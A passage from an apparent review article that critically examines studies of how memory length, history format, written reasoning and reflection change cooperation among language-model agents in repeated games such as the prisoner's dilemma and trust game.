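
### What the sentiment scores measure

Hishiki and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the short reasons agents give for their choices. They picked out sentences with words such as "past", "history" or "remember" and scored them from −1 to +1 with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to tell positive from negative text. In the first version of the paper, Gemini's average score fell from about +0.85 with no history to about −0.45 with a history of three interactions.

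The researchers read this as a sign that Gemini interprets its memories more negatively as they accumulate. But agents with more history also lived among more defectors, and an accurate description of being exploited sounds negative. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for the first 30 steps, before the population had settled. The score still fell, from about +0.4 to −0.1. This weakens the objection, but many defections can happen in 30 steps, and the gap was much smaller than over the whole run. To separate what an agent remembers from how it interprets it, researchers would have to give different agents the same record.

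The first version also reported the opposite trend for a second model, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Its cooperation rate rose from 0.279 with no history to 0.766 with three interactions, and the paper cited this contrast as evidence that a model's training determines whether memory helps or hurts. The revised version leaves out the Gemma results until the researchers have validated them. For now, the swarm study covers only one model and lacks its main evidence that memory has opposite effects in different models. Results for the larger Gemma-3-12B don't support that claim either. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, its cooperation fell in three of four games between 2 rounds of history and 80, and did not rise in the fourth.

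### Why the studies disagree

| | Fontana and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hishiki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | A program that always defects | One or two copies of the same model, with the same window | All neighbours on a map, run by the same model |
| Longest record | All 100 rounds | 80 rounds | 3 interactions per neighbour |
| What an agent with no history sees | Not tested | Nothing about its partner | Each neighbour's current strategy |
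| Effect of a longer record on cooperation | Up for Llama 2, none for the others | Up from 0 to 2 rounds, then mostly down | Down |

Most of the conflict between the Llama 2 results and the others comes from the difference in partners. When the partner is a program that defects whatever the model does, a longer record only adds evidence of a strategy that was clear after a few rounds, and cooperating more is a mistake. When two copies of a model play each other, their own moves make up the record, so a longer window changes how both play, and each then responds to the other's changed behaviour. More cooperation benefits both players in that setting, and Liu and colleagues call its loss the curse.

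Adding one past round raised average cooperation by 49 points in Liu and colleagues' window sweep, while adding one past interaction lowered it by 64 points in the swarm. The starting points differ, though, because a swarm agent without memory still sees its own current strategy and that of every neighbour, which is enough to play tit-for-tat. Having no memory in the swarm is therefore roughly like having one visible round in the window sweep, and the swarm has no counterpart to the rise that Liu and colleagues found between 0 and 1.

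Some of the difference remains after the starting points are lined up. Gemini's cooperation collapsed at a memory length where the models in the window sweep were near their best. Personalities account for much of this. The amount of text may matter too, because an agent that sees three interactions with each of 17 neighbours has about 50 entries in its prompt. An agent that must treat all its neighbours alike can also respond to one neighbour's defection by defecting against all of them.

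The game can also determine the direction of the effect, even with the same model and window. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, whether it saw 1 round or 80, but its cooperation rate in the trust game fell from 92.7% with 2 rounds to 7.3% with 80. Cooperation in the trust game requires the highest continuation probability of the four games, but 99% is well above that threshold, so the requirement can't explain the drop.

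### How the record is written

Besides window length, researchers choose how to present the past rounds, and the three studies used quite different formats. Fontana and colleagues wrote a full sentence for each move and each payoff, with the oldest round first and the actions named "Cooperate" and "Defect". Liu and colleagues used compact codes such as "R1: You=A0, P2=A1 → 2.0". The swarm study used a separate list of labelled fields for each neighbour, with the newest interaction first. None of the three studies tested a different order of the same entries, so whether the order mattered is unknown.

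Adding totals to the list of past rounds can help a model answer questions about the game. An early version of the prompt by Fontana and colleagues listed the rounds without totals, and Llama 2 did badly on questions about how often a player had chosen an action or how many points it had. When they added the totals, its answers became nearly perfect. They compared the two prompts only on these questions, so it isn't clear whether totals change cooperation.

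There are reasons to think they could. Totals make it easy to follow a rule like agent B's, which counts cooperative rounds, but they hide the order of moves, which players in the evolutionary models needed to return to cooperation after a mistake. Totals can also mislead. In the published example, the round 7 prompt shows rounds 2 to 6, and the line that begins "In total" adds up only those five rounds, so a reader could easily take it for the score of the whole game.

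*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* directly tested the format of the history. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the history shown as a table or a narrative, and with or without summary statistics. For comparison, the study also varied the prompt's description of the agent's persona and its framing of the game. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points.

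| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

Of the four differences in the first row, only GPT-5.2's is statistically significant. Gemini's is larger, but its games varied so much that the difference could be chance. Picking the largest gap among several pairs also inflates the differences. So for these models, the layout of a short record matters little. It could matter more with 80 rounds, since a table of nine rounds is easy to read in any layout.

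GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description of a strategic persona and 23.0% of the time with a more descriptive version of the same persona. The decline in the swarm study might therefore have been different if Hishiki and colleagues had described personalities in words instead of as numbers from 0 to 1.

The widest comparison of formats comes from Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. Their agents repeatedly choose a route through a road network in which every road gets slower as more agents use it or has a fixed travel time. The researchers always kept the whole history, but wrote it in eight ways, by combining three choices:

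- The prompt is either the full chat so far, including the agent's own earlier answers, or a summary, typically a table of results.
- It lists either the agent's own past routes or everyone's.
- It gives either the agent's payoffs or its regrets. A regret is the difference between what the agent got and what its best choice would have earned.

Play was steadier and closer to the equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its route, when the prompt used a summary, regrets and only the agent's own routes. Play was worse with the full chat, which also includes the agent's old reasoning.

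It would be a mistake to carry these recommendations over to games about cooperation. In a traffic game, playing closer to equilibrium means choosing routes sensibly. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it means defecting. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the record would contain these numbers:

| Agent's move | Partner's move | Agent's points | Agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
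| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |

An agent that sees its own moves and points can work out everything its partner did, because all four outcomes pay differently. If it sees its own moves and regrets instead, it can't tell what its partner did whenever it defects, because the regret is then 0 either way. While defecting, it couldn't notice that a partner had gone back to cooperating and forgive it in response. The regret is also highest after mutual cooperation, so a format that steadied the traffic game would make the best joint outcome of the prisoner's dilemma look like the agent's worst choice.

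## Length, content or reasoning: what causes the change

When an agent's window grows from 2 rounds to 80, its prompt gets longer, old defections stay visible, and the model has more to reason about. Any of these could explain why cooperation fell in most pairings in the window sweep. Liu and colleagues ran four more experiments to separate these possible causes.

### Rewriting the record

In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperate and earn 10 points. In the strongest version, 78 rounds were invented and the last 2 were real. If length alone lowered cooperation, the rate should have stayed as low as with 80 real rounds. The table compares the cooperation rates, in percent, with those for a plain short window.

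| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented, then 2 real | 10 real rounds only | 70 invented, then 10 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 | 31.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 | 8.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 | 32.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 | 21.3 | 70.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 39.3 | 32.7 |

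With 78 invented rounds, cooperation rose in all five models, so an 80-round prompt doesn't by itself stop them from cooperating.

The invented rounds hide old defections, but they also show both agents a history of constant cooperation, which gives them a reason to continue. In every model, 78 invented rounds worked better than a plain two-round window, which only hides the defections. The gain was 8 to 47 points, so part of the recovery comes from the false record of cooperation.

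The invented rounds no longer raised cooperation when half the record was real. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, Gemma cooperated 10.6% of the time, about the same as with 40 real rounds alone (11.8%). Mistral cooperated less with the mixture (28.5%) than with 40 real rounds alone (38.3%) or with 80 (34.8%). Liu and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a record that begins with steady cooperation and then turns to defection makes the partner look less trustworthy.

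A second version, in the traveler's dilemma, tests content better because it compares two kinds of invented records of the same length. One contains only mutual cooperation. For the other, the program drew claims in the same proportions as agents' real claims, then rounded each to the nearest extreme, so that 2 and 3 became 2, and 4 and 5 became 5.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 78 cooperative, then 2 real | 78 mixed, then 2 real |
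|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 | 25.2 | 52.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 35.3 | 70.3 | 99.0 | 94.5 |

Adding 78 cooperative rounds to a two-round window did not change how much GPT-OSS-20B cooperated, so the extra length did not reduce cooperation and the cooperative history did not raise it. Adding 78 mixed rounds lowered its cooperation almost to the level seen with the real record. For this model in this game, the content of the old rounds accounts for the decline.

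Gemma's result is harder to interpret. The model cooperated 94.5% of the time when given a record meant to resemble its own play, although its own play had led to 35.3% cooperation. This may be because changing every claim of 4 to a 5 made the record look friendlier than the original play. The other two models, both Llamas, cooperated nearly all the time in this game whatever the record contained.

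Research outside games offers some evidence that length itself is a cause, but not at this scale. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy falls as prompts grow, even with little or nothing in them to distract the model. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes one of its methods, which was to mask the extra text so that the model skips over it. Masking 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered a model's accuracy on a retrieval task by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Visible blank space did lower accuracy on another test at 4,096 tokens, but not at 2,048. Eighty rounds in the compact code that Liu and colleagues use probably take up fewer than 2,000 tokens.

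### Removing the written reasoning

In the main experiments, each agent wrote up to 500 words of reasoning before its move. Liu and colleagues repeated the whole sweep with a prompt that asked only for the move. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history visible, this change raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation from 6.9% to 100%.

That is the largest change among the 28 pairings of a model with a game. The paper's summary table lists, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most harm, so it can't show how common the harm was. Averages over all seven models (in percent) give a fairer view:

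| Game | 2 rounds, with reasoning | 80 rounds, with reasoning | 2 rounds, without | 80 rounds, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 98 | 87 | 100 | 89 |
| Public goods | 78 | 51 | 75 | 56 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 74 | 39 | 64 | 57 |
| Trust game | 58 | 23 | 62 | 40 |
| All four | 77 | 50 | 75 | 60 |

Cooperation fell by 27 percentage points between 2 rounds and 80 when the agents wrote out their reasoning and by 15 when they didn't, so reasoning seems to explain a little under half of the decline. At 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 pairings, unchanged at 100% in 7 and lower in 4. Three of the 17 account for about 80% of the net gain. In the public goods game, Gemma's cooperation dropped from 53% with reasoning to 0% without it.

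OpenAI trained the two GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so an instruction to give no explanation may not have stopped them from reasoning. That could be why they changed less than the other five.

The results without reasoning also look odd at a memory window of three rounds. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 60.9% of the time at three rounds but 100% at every other window from 1 to 80. In the public goods game, Gemma cooperated 79.2% of the time at three rounds and 0% at every other window. Both figures are close to those with reasoning (50.8% and 71.0%), as are several others at three rounds, so some of these runs may have had reasoning switched on by mistake. The comparison above is unaffected because it uses only the windows of 2 and 80 rounds.

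Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads models to treat the record of past defections as grounds for retaliation. Llama's 100% cooperation rate can't support this conclusion, because a pair that always cooperates has no defections in its record. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Llama had completely different histories, and the difference may have begun in the first few rounds. To test the claim, researchers would have to give both versions the same record, with defections in it.

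Models can certainly retaliate without writing anything first, as GPT-4o did when Pal and colleagues asked it for a single letter.

Llama's answer without reasoning also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In the trust game, Llama never cooperated when it had no history. With any window except three, it cooperated practically every time, which must include nearly all of its opening moves. The record is empty in round 1 whatever the window, so in the published template the opening prompts differ only in the sentence that gives the window's length. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Without reasoning, larger Llama and Qwen models cooperated at or near 100% when the moves were labeled Cooperate and Defect, whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the moves Circle and Square,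 play became mixed. So it would be a mistake to treat the no-reasoning result as the model's true character and to assume that reasoning corrupts it.

Other studies disagree about how much reasoning matters. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated almost as often as the standard version (26.5% vs. 28.5% of the time).

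### Counting words and training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the agents' reasoning. In more than 378,000 pieces of reasoning, they counted forward-looking words ("future", "reputation", "forgive") and history-following ones ("risk", "betray", "pattern"). When agents could see 80 rounds, forward-looking words made up 50% of the matches in the pairings the researchers call memory immune and 34% in the others. Using a second pair of word lists, they found that defensive words stayed about as frequent as the window grew, while cooperative words became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B between 2 rounds and 80. They conclude that agents lose the intention to cooperate rather than becoming more suspicious.

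The word lists are weak evidence of why an agent chose its move, because the differences in vocabulary may mostly describe the game so far. The forward-looking list includes phrases such as "maintain cooperat" and "mutual cooperat", which any agent in a cooperating pair will use to describe its game. The history-following list includes "consistently", which suits an 80-round record better than a two-round one. A simple count also registers "trust" as cooperative in "I can't trust Player 2".

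Matching phrases in a model's written reasoning is less crude than counting single words, but it can still misidentify the model's decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played poker and wrote out their reasoning. When a program guessed each decision from phrases such as "should raise", the guess contradicted the actual move in 22% to 26% of cases. When the models stated their decision in a marked line, it contradicted the move in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. The guesses were often wrong because the models mentioned options that they went on to reject.

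A better method is to question the model while it reasons. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* splits the reasoning for each round into sentences and uses multiple-choice questions at each step to find out what the model believes and what it would do. The model's beliefs tended to change before its chosen action did. Nobody has yet done this with records of different lengths.

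A correlation between words and moves proves little, so Liu and colleagues tried to change the reasoning directly. They collected reasoning from six models playing the public goods game and had Llama-3.3-70B grade 12,000 samples for how forward-looking, coherent and specific they were. Further filtering left 1,751 samples, which they used to fine-tune Mistral-7B with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then tested the fine-tuned model on all four games. The table gives Mistral-7B's cooperation rate in percent before and after training.

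| Game | 2 rounds, before | 2 rounds, after | 80 rounds, before | 80 rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (the training game) | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100 | 85.3 | 100 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 |

Cooperation rose in three games that Mistral had not trained on, and its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding barely changed. Mistral may have learned to think about the future, or it may simply have learned to cooperate, since 98% of the training samples ended in a cooperative move. Liu and colleagues selected the samples by their reasoning, not by the move, but they acknowledge that the two are correlated.

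The traveler's dilemma is the best evidence that the trained model learned more than a label. The cooperative move is A0 in the public goods game and, according to the prompts published in the appendix, also in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. (The main text contradicts the appendix, saying that the prisoner's dilemma used different labels.) A model that had only learned to answer A0 would therefore cooperate in all three. In the traveler's dilemma, the cooperative move is A3, and A0 is the least cooperative. The trained model still cooperated far more in this game than it did before training, although at some memory windows between an eighth and a quarter of the runs collapsed into defection.

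This still doesn't connect forward-looking reasoning to the effect of memory. Training raised cooperation at two rounds as well as at 80, so it made Mistral more cooperative in general. Mistral was also an odd choice for studying the decline, since its cooperation in the trust game had hardly fallen. Useful controls would be to train a copy on samples that end in cooperation but don't mention the future, and to play the trained model against a partner that defects. If it cooperates with that partner too, it has become easy to exploit, and its tolerance of old defections isn't a sign of better reasoning.

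### Two rounds of memory against eighty

In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that sees 2 rounds with a copy of the same model that sees 80, the "forgivers" and "grudge-holders" mentioned earlier. Both play the same game and produce a single history, so any gap between them must come from how much of it each one sees. In the trust game, the cooperation rates in percent were:

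| Model | Both see 2 | Both see 80 | Mixed pair: agent with 2 | Mixed pair: agent with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 38.0 | 17.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 22.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1 | 6.1 | 32.2 | 12.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.2 | 2.0 | 32.3 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

When a long-memory agent was paired with a short-memory agent, the long-memory agent cooperated less in all five models. In every model except Mistral, the gap between the two agents was between two fifths and two thirds of the drop in cooperation seen when both agents' memories were lengthened from 2 rounds to 80. The rest of the drop presumably comes from the two agents reacting to each other. Gemma's long-memory agent cooperated 17.7% of the time with its forgiving short-memory partner, but only 9.5% with another long-memory agent. The short-memory agent cooperated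 less in the mixed pair than it would have with another short-memory agent.

The agent with two rounds of memory was always Player 1, and Liu and colleagues don't report a run with the roles swapped. The prompt mentions the player number, so the number could have a small effect. More importantly, the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, because the agent with 80 rounds of memory has a longer prompt and also sees more old defections.

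The paper describes distrust as contagious in the three-player public goods game, and its results support this for two of the five models. Replacing one of three short-memory agents with a long-memory one lowered the group's cooperation from 47.4% to 28.2% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 76.3% to 61.8% in Mistral. Gemma's cooperation fell by less than the margin of error, and Llama-3.3-70B's stayed at 100%. Llama-4-Scout groups cooperated 82.6% of the time with no long-memory agents, 88.7% with one, 90.1% with two and 45.8% with three.

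### Would stronger models do the same?

These experiments used open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, according to their names. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models notice old defections but cooperate anyway because they think ahead. Their data only partly support this, because cooperation declined in three of the four games with the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, but in only one with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

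Frontier models may well behave differently, but size and quality don't predict how. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models, whose cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. The company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Those games lasted 5 to 20 rounds, so they don't show how an 80-round record would affect cooperation. Nobody has yet tested a frontier model in a repeated game after rewriting its long record.

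### How one defection leads to more

In the mixed pairs, agents react to each other's reactions. A long record makes this worse because the agents can still see the results of every earlier reaction. Early events can then determine how the rest of the game goes, which is known as path dependence.

A simple model shows that this can happen without any grudge. Suppose that before each move, each of two agents picks one past move at random from the full record, its own or its partner's, and repeats it. So far, one of them has defected once. If they have played 5 rounds, 9 of the 10 recorded moves are cooperative, and every later move has on average a 90% chance of being cooperative. If they have played 50 rounds, 99 of the 100 moves are cooperative and the chance is 99%. The defection therefore lowers later cooperation ten times as much after 5 rounds as after 50. Games that start the same way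 can also end up with different cooperation rates. If the players made different moves in round 1, half the record is cooperative, but the long-run rate in any one game could end up anywhere between 0 and 100%.

The record gets worse faster when agents retaliate than when they copy, because each agent sees its partner's punishment as a new defection. If the prompt shows the last two rounds, two cooperative rounds clear the record, but if it shows the last 80, the original defection and every reply to it stay in the prompt for 80 rounds each.

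The reasoning Liu and colleagues publish for Gemma in the trust game fits this. When it could see two past rounds, Gemma wrote in round 3 that its partner had defected but that it would cooperate anyway to break the pattern. When it could see 80, it wrote in round 256 that its partner consistently defected and that it would keep mirroring this. Its partner was another copy of Gemma, which had the same reason to defect.

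Language models may also copy their own past behaviour. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on eight tasks, including mazes and web shopping, and found that they imitate their earlier responses more as the context grows. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. The effect may be weaker in the trust game, because agents there see only a code such as "You=A1" instead of rereading their full responses. If it carries over, it would help explain why 78 invented rounds of "You=A0" were so effective.

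Path dependence should make some runs end in cooperation and others in defection, and results did vary widely between runs for some combinations of model and game. For Llama-4-Scout in the public goods game, the standard deviation was 0.2 points with two rounds in view and 24.0 with 80. In the trust game, though, the standard deviation at 80 rounds was below 5 points for every model, and cooperation collapsed in every run for five of the seven. If collapse depended only on a chance early defection, a few of those runs should have kept cooperating. More likely, these models defect early in nearly every trust game, where a lone defector earns 20 points instead of 10, and the long record then keeps cooperation from recovering.

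How partners react to each other also matters in newer models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the same change in persona wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when two copies of the model played each other, but by only 27 points against fixed programs. The shift was also larger between copies for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 29 points), but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek V3.2. A fixed program that ignores the agent's moves can't produce a spiral of retaliation.

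### Erasing the record in round 14

*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting old defections from the record in the middle of a game did not bring cooperation back. Cooperation should have recovered if those defections were keeping agents defecting. The paper tested GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash in games of 20 rounds, numbered 0 to 19. In round 14, the program deleted the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last 3 or 7 rounds, or left it alone as a control. In half of the runs, the agents saw no history at any point.

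| Change in round 14 | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.36 |
| Opponent's defections deleted | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.06 |
| Last 3 rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.37 |
| Last 7 rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.04 |

Cooperation fell slightly more in the control than in the runs where Monoli and colleagues deleted the defections. They nevertheless conclude that deleting the defections deepens the collapse in cooperation and that an agent keeps retaliating without evidence of the defections.

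The runs without any history show how much of this is noise. Those agents had nothing to erase, so the four conditions were identical for them, yet the change ranged from −0.69 to −5.95 points, a wider range than the one in the table.

Much of the fall comes from including round 0 in the "before" period. Agents that could see the history cooperated in round 0, before they knew anything about the opponent, and almost stopped after its first defection. In the control, their cooperation rate fell from 100% to 4% in one round. Their average for rounds 0 to 13 was 16.8%, but without round 0 it was about 10.4%. After round 14 it was 9.2%. So once these agents had seen the opponent play, they cooperated at about the same low rate before and after the change.

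The bigger problem is that the opponent is a program that always defects, like the one in the Llama 2 tests, so an agent that went back to cooperating would only lose points. Keeping the last 3 or 7 rounds leaves a record in which the opponent only defects. Deleting the defections clears the opponent's moves, but it defects again in the next round, and one defection had been enough to end cooperation at the start. The experiment therefore can't show whether two agents stuck in mutual retaliation would recover if both lost the record, as we would expect from the work of Liu and colleagues.

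The paper's measure of forgiveness has a related flaw. Monoli and colleagues report that before round 14, agents cooperated after a defection only 8.3% of the time. They describe this as the response to the opponent's defections, but their figures include 650 cases that followed a cooperative move, and this opponent never cooperated. The figures must refer to the agent's own previous move, so they measure how often an agent switched between cooperating and defecting.

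Finally, the deletion was incomplete. In half of the runs, agents wrote reflections on the game that went into their later prompts, and the program did not remove these when it changed the record. An agent with a cleared log could still read its own earlier comment that its opponent always defects. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points in the runs with reflections and by 2.7 in those without. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models in conversations hold on to their earlier reasoning even when new information has made it obsolete, and about as strongly when the reasoning was bad as when it was good.

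## Reflections and fixed beliefs about partners

When Monoli and colleagues deleted an opponent's defections from the log, the agents' own comments about those defections stayed in the prompt. Comments can also outlast the record of the events without such deletions. For example, a reflection such as "Ben can't be relied on with shared money" may replace "Ben kept the takings on day 12" in the prompt. The model then also reads that reflection when it writes new ones, so one incident can become a fixed belief.

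### From one bad day to a settled belief

Suppose Ana's program uses the scored retrieval and the reflection procedure described earlier, and Ben goes back to sharing on day 13. This table uses invented ratings and wording to illustrate one possible chain of events.

| When | What happens in Ana's memory | Contrary evidence that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Day 12, noon | The program stores "Ben is keeping the takings from the stall", importance 9 | None yet, because the stream still holds eleven records of sharing, each rated 2 |
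| Day 12, evening | The model reads the 100 latest records and asks, "Can Ana trust Ben with money?" | Most of the days of sharing, which are too old to be among the 100 |
| Day 12, evening | The model writes "Ben can't be relied on with shared money", citing the betrayal, and the program stores it with importance 8 | The count, which was one bad day in twelve |
| Day 13 | Meeting Ben retrieves the belief, so Ana keeps the takings while Ben shares | Ben's return to sharing, which becomes one more record rated 2 |
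| Day 14 | Ben keeps the takings in reply, and the program stores a second betrayal, importance 9 | Ana's own defection the day before, which explains Ben's |
| Day 14, evening | The model reads both betrayals and the first belief, and writes "Ben is dishonest" | The twelve days on which Ben shared |

The 100 records cover roughly half a day in the simulated town, where agents reflect two or three times a day, with about 75 minor events to each reflection. The model therefore bases its questions about Ben on a few hours in which he did one memorable thing. Each question is then used to search the whole stream, which could still retrieve the days of sharing, but they compete for space with a betrayal that is newer and has a much higher rating.

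Now suppose Ben is more patient and shares for the next 30 days whatever Ana does. If ratings in the stream run from 1 to 10, the belief's 8 scales to 0.78 and the 2 for each new record of sharing scales to 0.11, so the belief leads by 0.67 on importance. The new records close little of that gap through recency, because every retrieval renews the belief, and a day without retrieval lowers its recency score by only about 0.11. The belief's wording is also closer to a question about Ana's relationship with Ben than the wording of a note about where he put the money. None of the 30 new records would outrank the belief, so the model could see the pattern only if the prompt had room for many of the records at once.

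In some designs, an agent's new belief about a partner always depends partly on its old one. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents update a partner's reputation using its previous reputation and their impression of the latest encounter. They also share reputations as gossip, so an agent can receive a judgment of another agent it has never met.

### Reputations among copies of one model

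The Avalon agents in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* developed different reputations although they had no lasting differences in model or role. In the paper's longest tournament, five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games. "Alice" and "Eve" differed in little except their names, their seats and what the agents had written about themselves and each other.

After 20 games, the agents' notes contained 76 positive descriptions of Alice, such as "trustworthy" or "reliable", and 29 of Eve. Over the remaining games, the two players with the most praise got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that went to the two with the least. Leaving out the places that players gave themselves reduces the difference to 38%. This is one tournament with two players in each group, so it can't prove that the notes caused the difference.

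The descriptions also partly restate the roles, which the agents knew by the time they wrote them. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. An early run of good roles could therefore give a player a good reputation that has no bearing on the next game. The agents sometimes noticed this problem. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", and Eve suggested avoiding the usual trusted pairs.

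A belief about others can also change an agent's choices without improving the results. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* found this for agents that choose which peers to ask for help with a question.

### Removing the reflection module

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests reflection in a social dilemma. Its agents play a donation game in which a donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to repay them. The recipient sends the whole group a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to mockery. Later donors can read these messages before deciding whether to help.

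Before each decision, the model also reviews everything the agent has seen and writes down how the agent can best pursue its own long-term payoff. The program adds this reflection to the agent's memory. In the ablation, the agents had only the current situation and the message history. The table gives the percentage of donors who cooperated, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip and reflection | Gossip, no reflection |
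|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 98 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 98 |

Without reflection, Kimi and Qwen defected in every round of every run. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip drives cooperation and that reflection only helps weaker models. Their conclusion fits five of the eight models, but for Kimi and Qwen, removing reflection reduced cooperation as much as removing gossip did. Removing reflection raised Gemini's cooperation from 60%, the lowest of the eight models, to nearly 100%. The 60% figure has a standard error of 22 points, so the rise could be chance. Gemini's cooperation also rose, to 91%, when the researchers kept reflection but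 removed a passage about game-theoretic equilibrium from the prompt.

Gemini ranks as the least cooperative of the eight models in the full design. Without reflection, it ranks ahead of o4-mini, and Kimi and Qwen look like pure defectors. Both rankings are valid, but each applies to models with a particular memory design, which a leaderboard that lists only model names leaves out. The top five models scored 94% or more in both versions, which gives some support to the disposition view. But four of those five never cooperated without gossip, so even their disposition is to cooperate when a record of others' conduct is available.

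It is less clear that Kimi and Qwen collapsed because they lost their memories. The scores imply that each agent played only eight rounds, four of them as donor, so few reflections could build up. The published examples are mostly calculations about strategy, such as o4-mini's argument that defecting saves 1 point now but forfeits larger donations later. Removing the module took away both the stored notes and a chance to reason before acting. o4-mini and DeepSeek in thinking mode still reason before they answer without the module. The paper groups Kimi and Qwen with the reasoning models, but both are instruct versions that answer without a long thinking stage, so reflection may have been their main chance to work out that a good reputation earns more points.

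The chat models complicate this explanation because they almost always cooperated without any reflection. The results of Liu and colleagues also complicate it, since removing written reasoning usually raised cooperation. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of a stored belief, agents could write a reflection before each move and delete it before the next. If Kimi still cooperated, its cooperation would depend on the reasoning rather than the stored belief.

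### Ablations of other kinds of memory

*NetworkGames* (2025) gave agents personalities, placed them on a network and removed parts of their prompts one at a time. Removing the history between two partners left cooperation almost unchanged at about 49%. Removing the information about how the neighbourhood behaved cut it from about 45% to 25%. The paper concludes that agents act more on their personalities than on what a partner did before. Alternatively, the missing history may have mattered less because agents could still see whether their neighbours were cooperating.

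Changing the memory window also had no significant effect in the second case study of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, where 100 agents with opinions on AI regulation interacted on a social network. But the researchers kept every agent's opinion fixed throughout the run, so agents could not form new opinions from incidents they remembered. These results don't rule out an effect of memory in simulations where beliefs can change.

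### Errors that protect themselves

Du calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory. If an agent wrongly concludes that a certain software request always fails, it will stop making the request and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. A related risk is over-generalisation, where the agent applies a lesson from one setting to another where it doesn't hold. Both get worse the longer an agent runs, because a mistaken note can influence more decisions.

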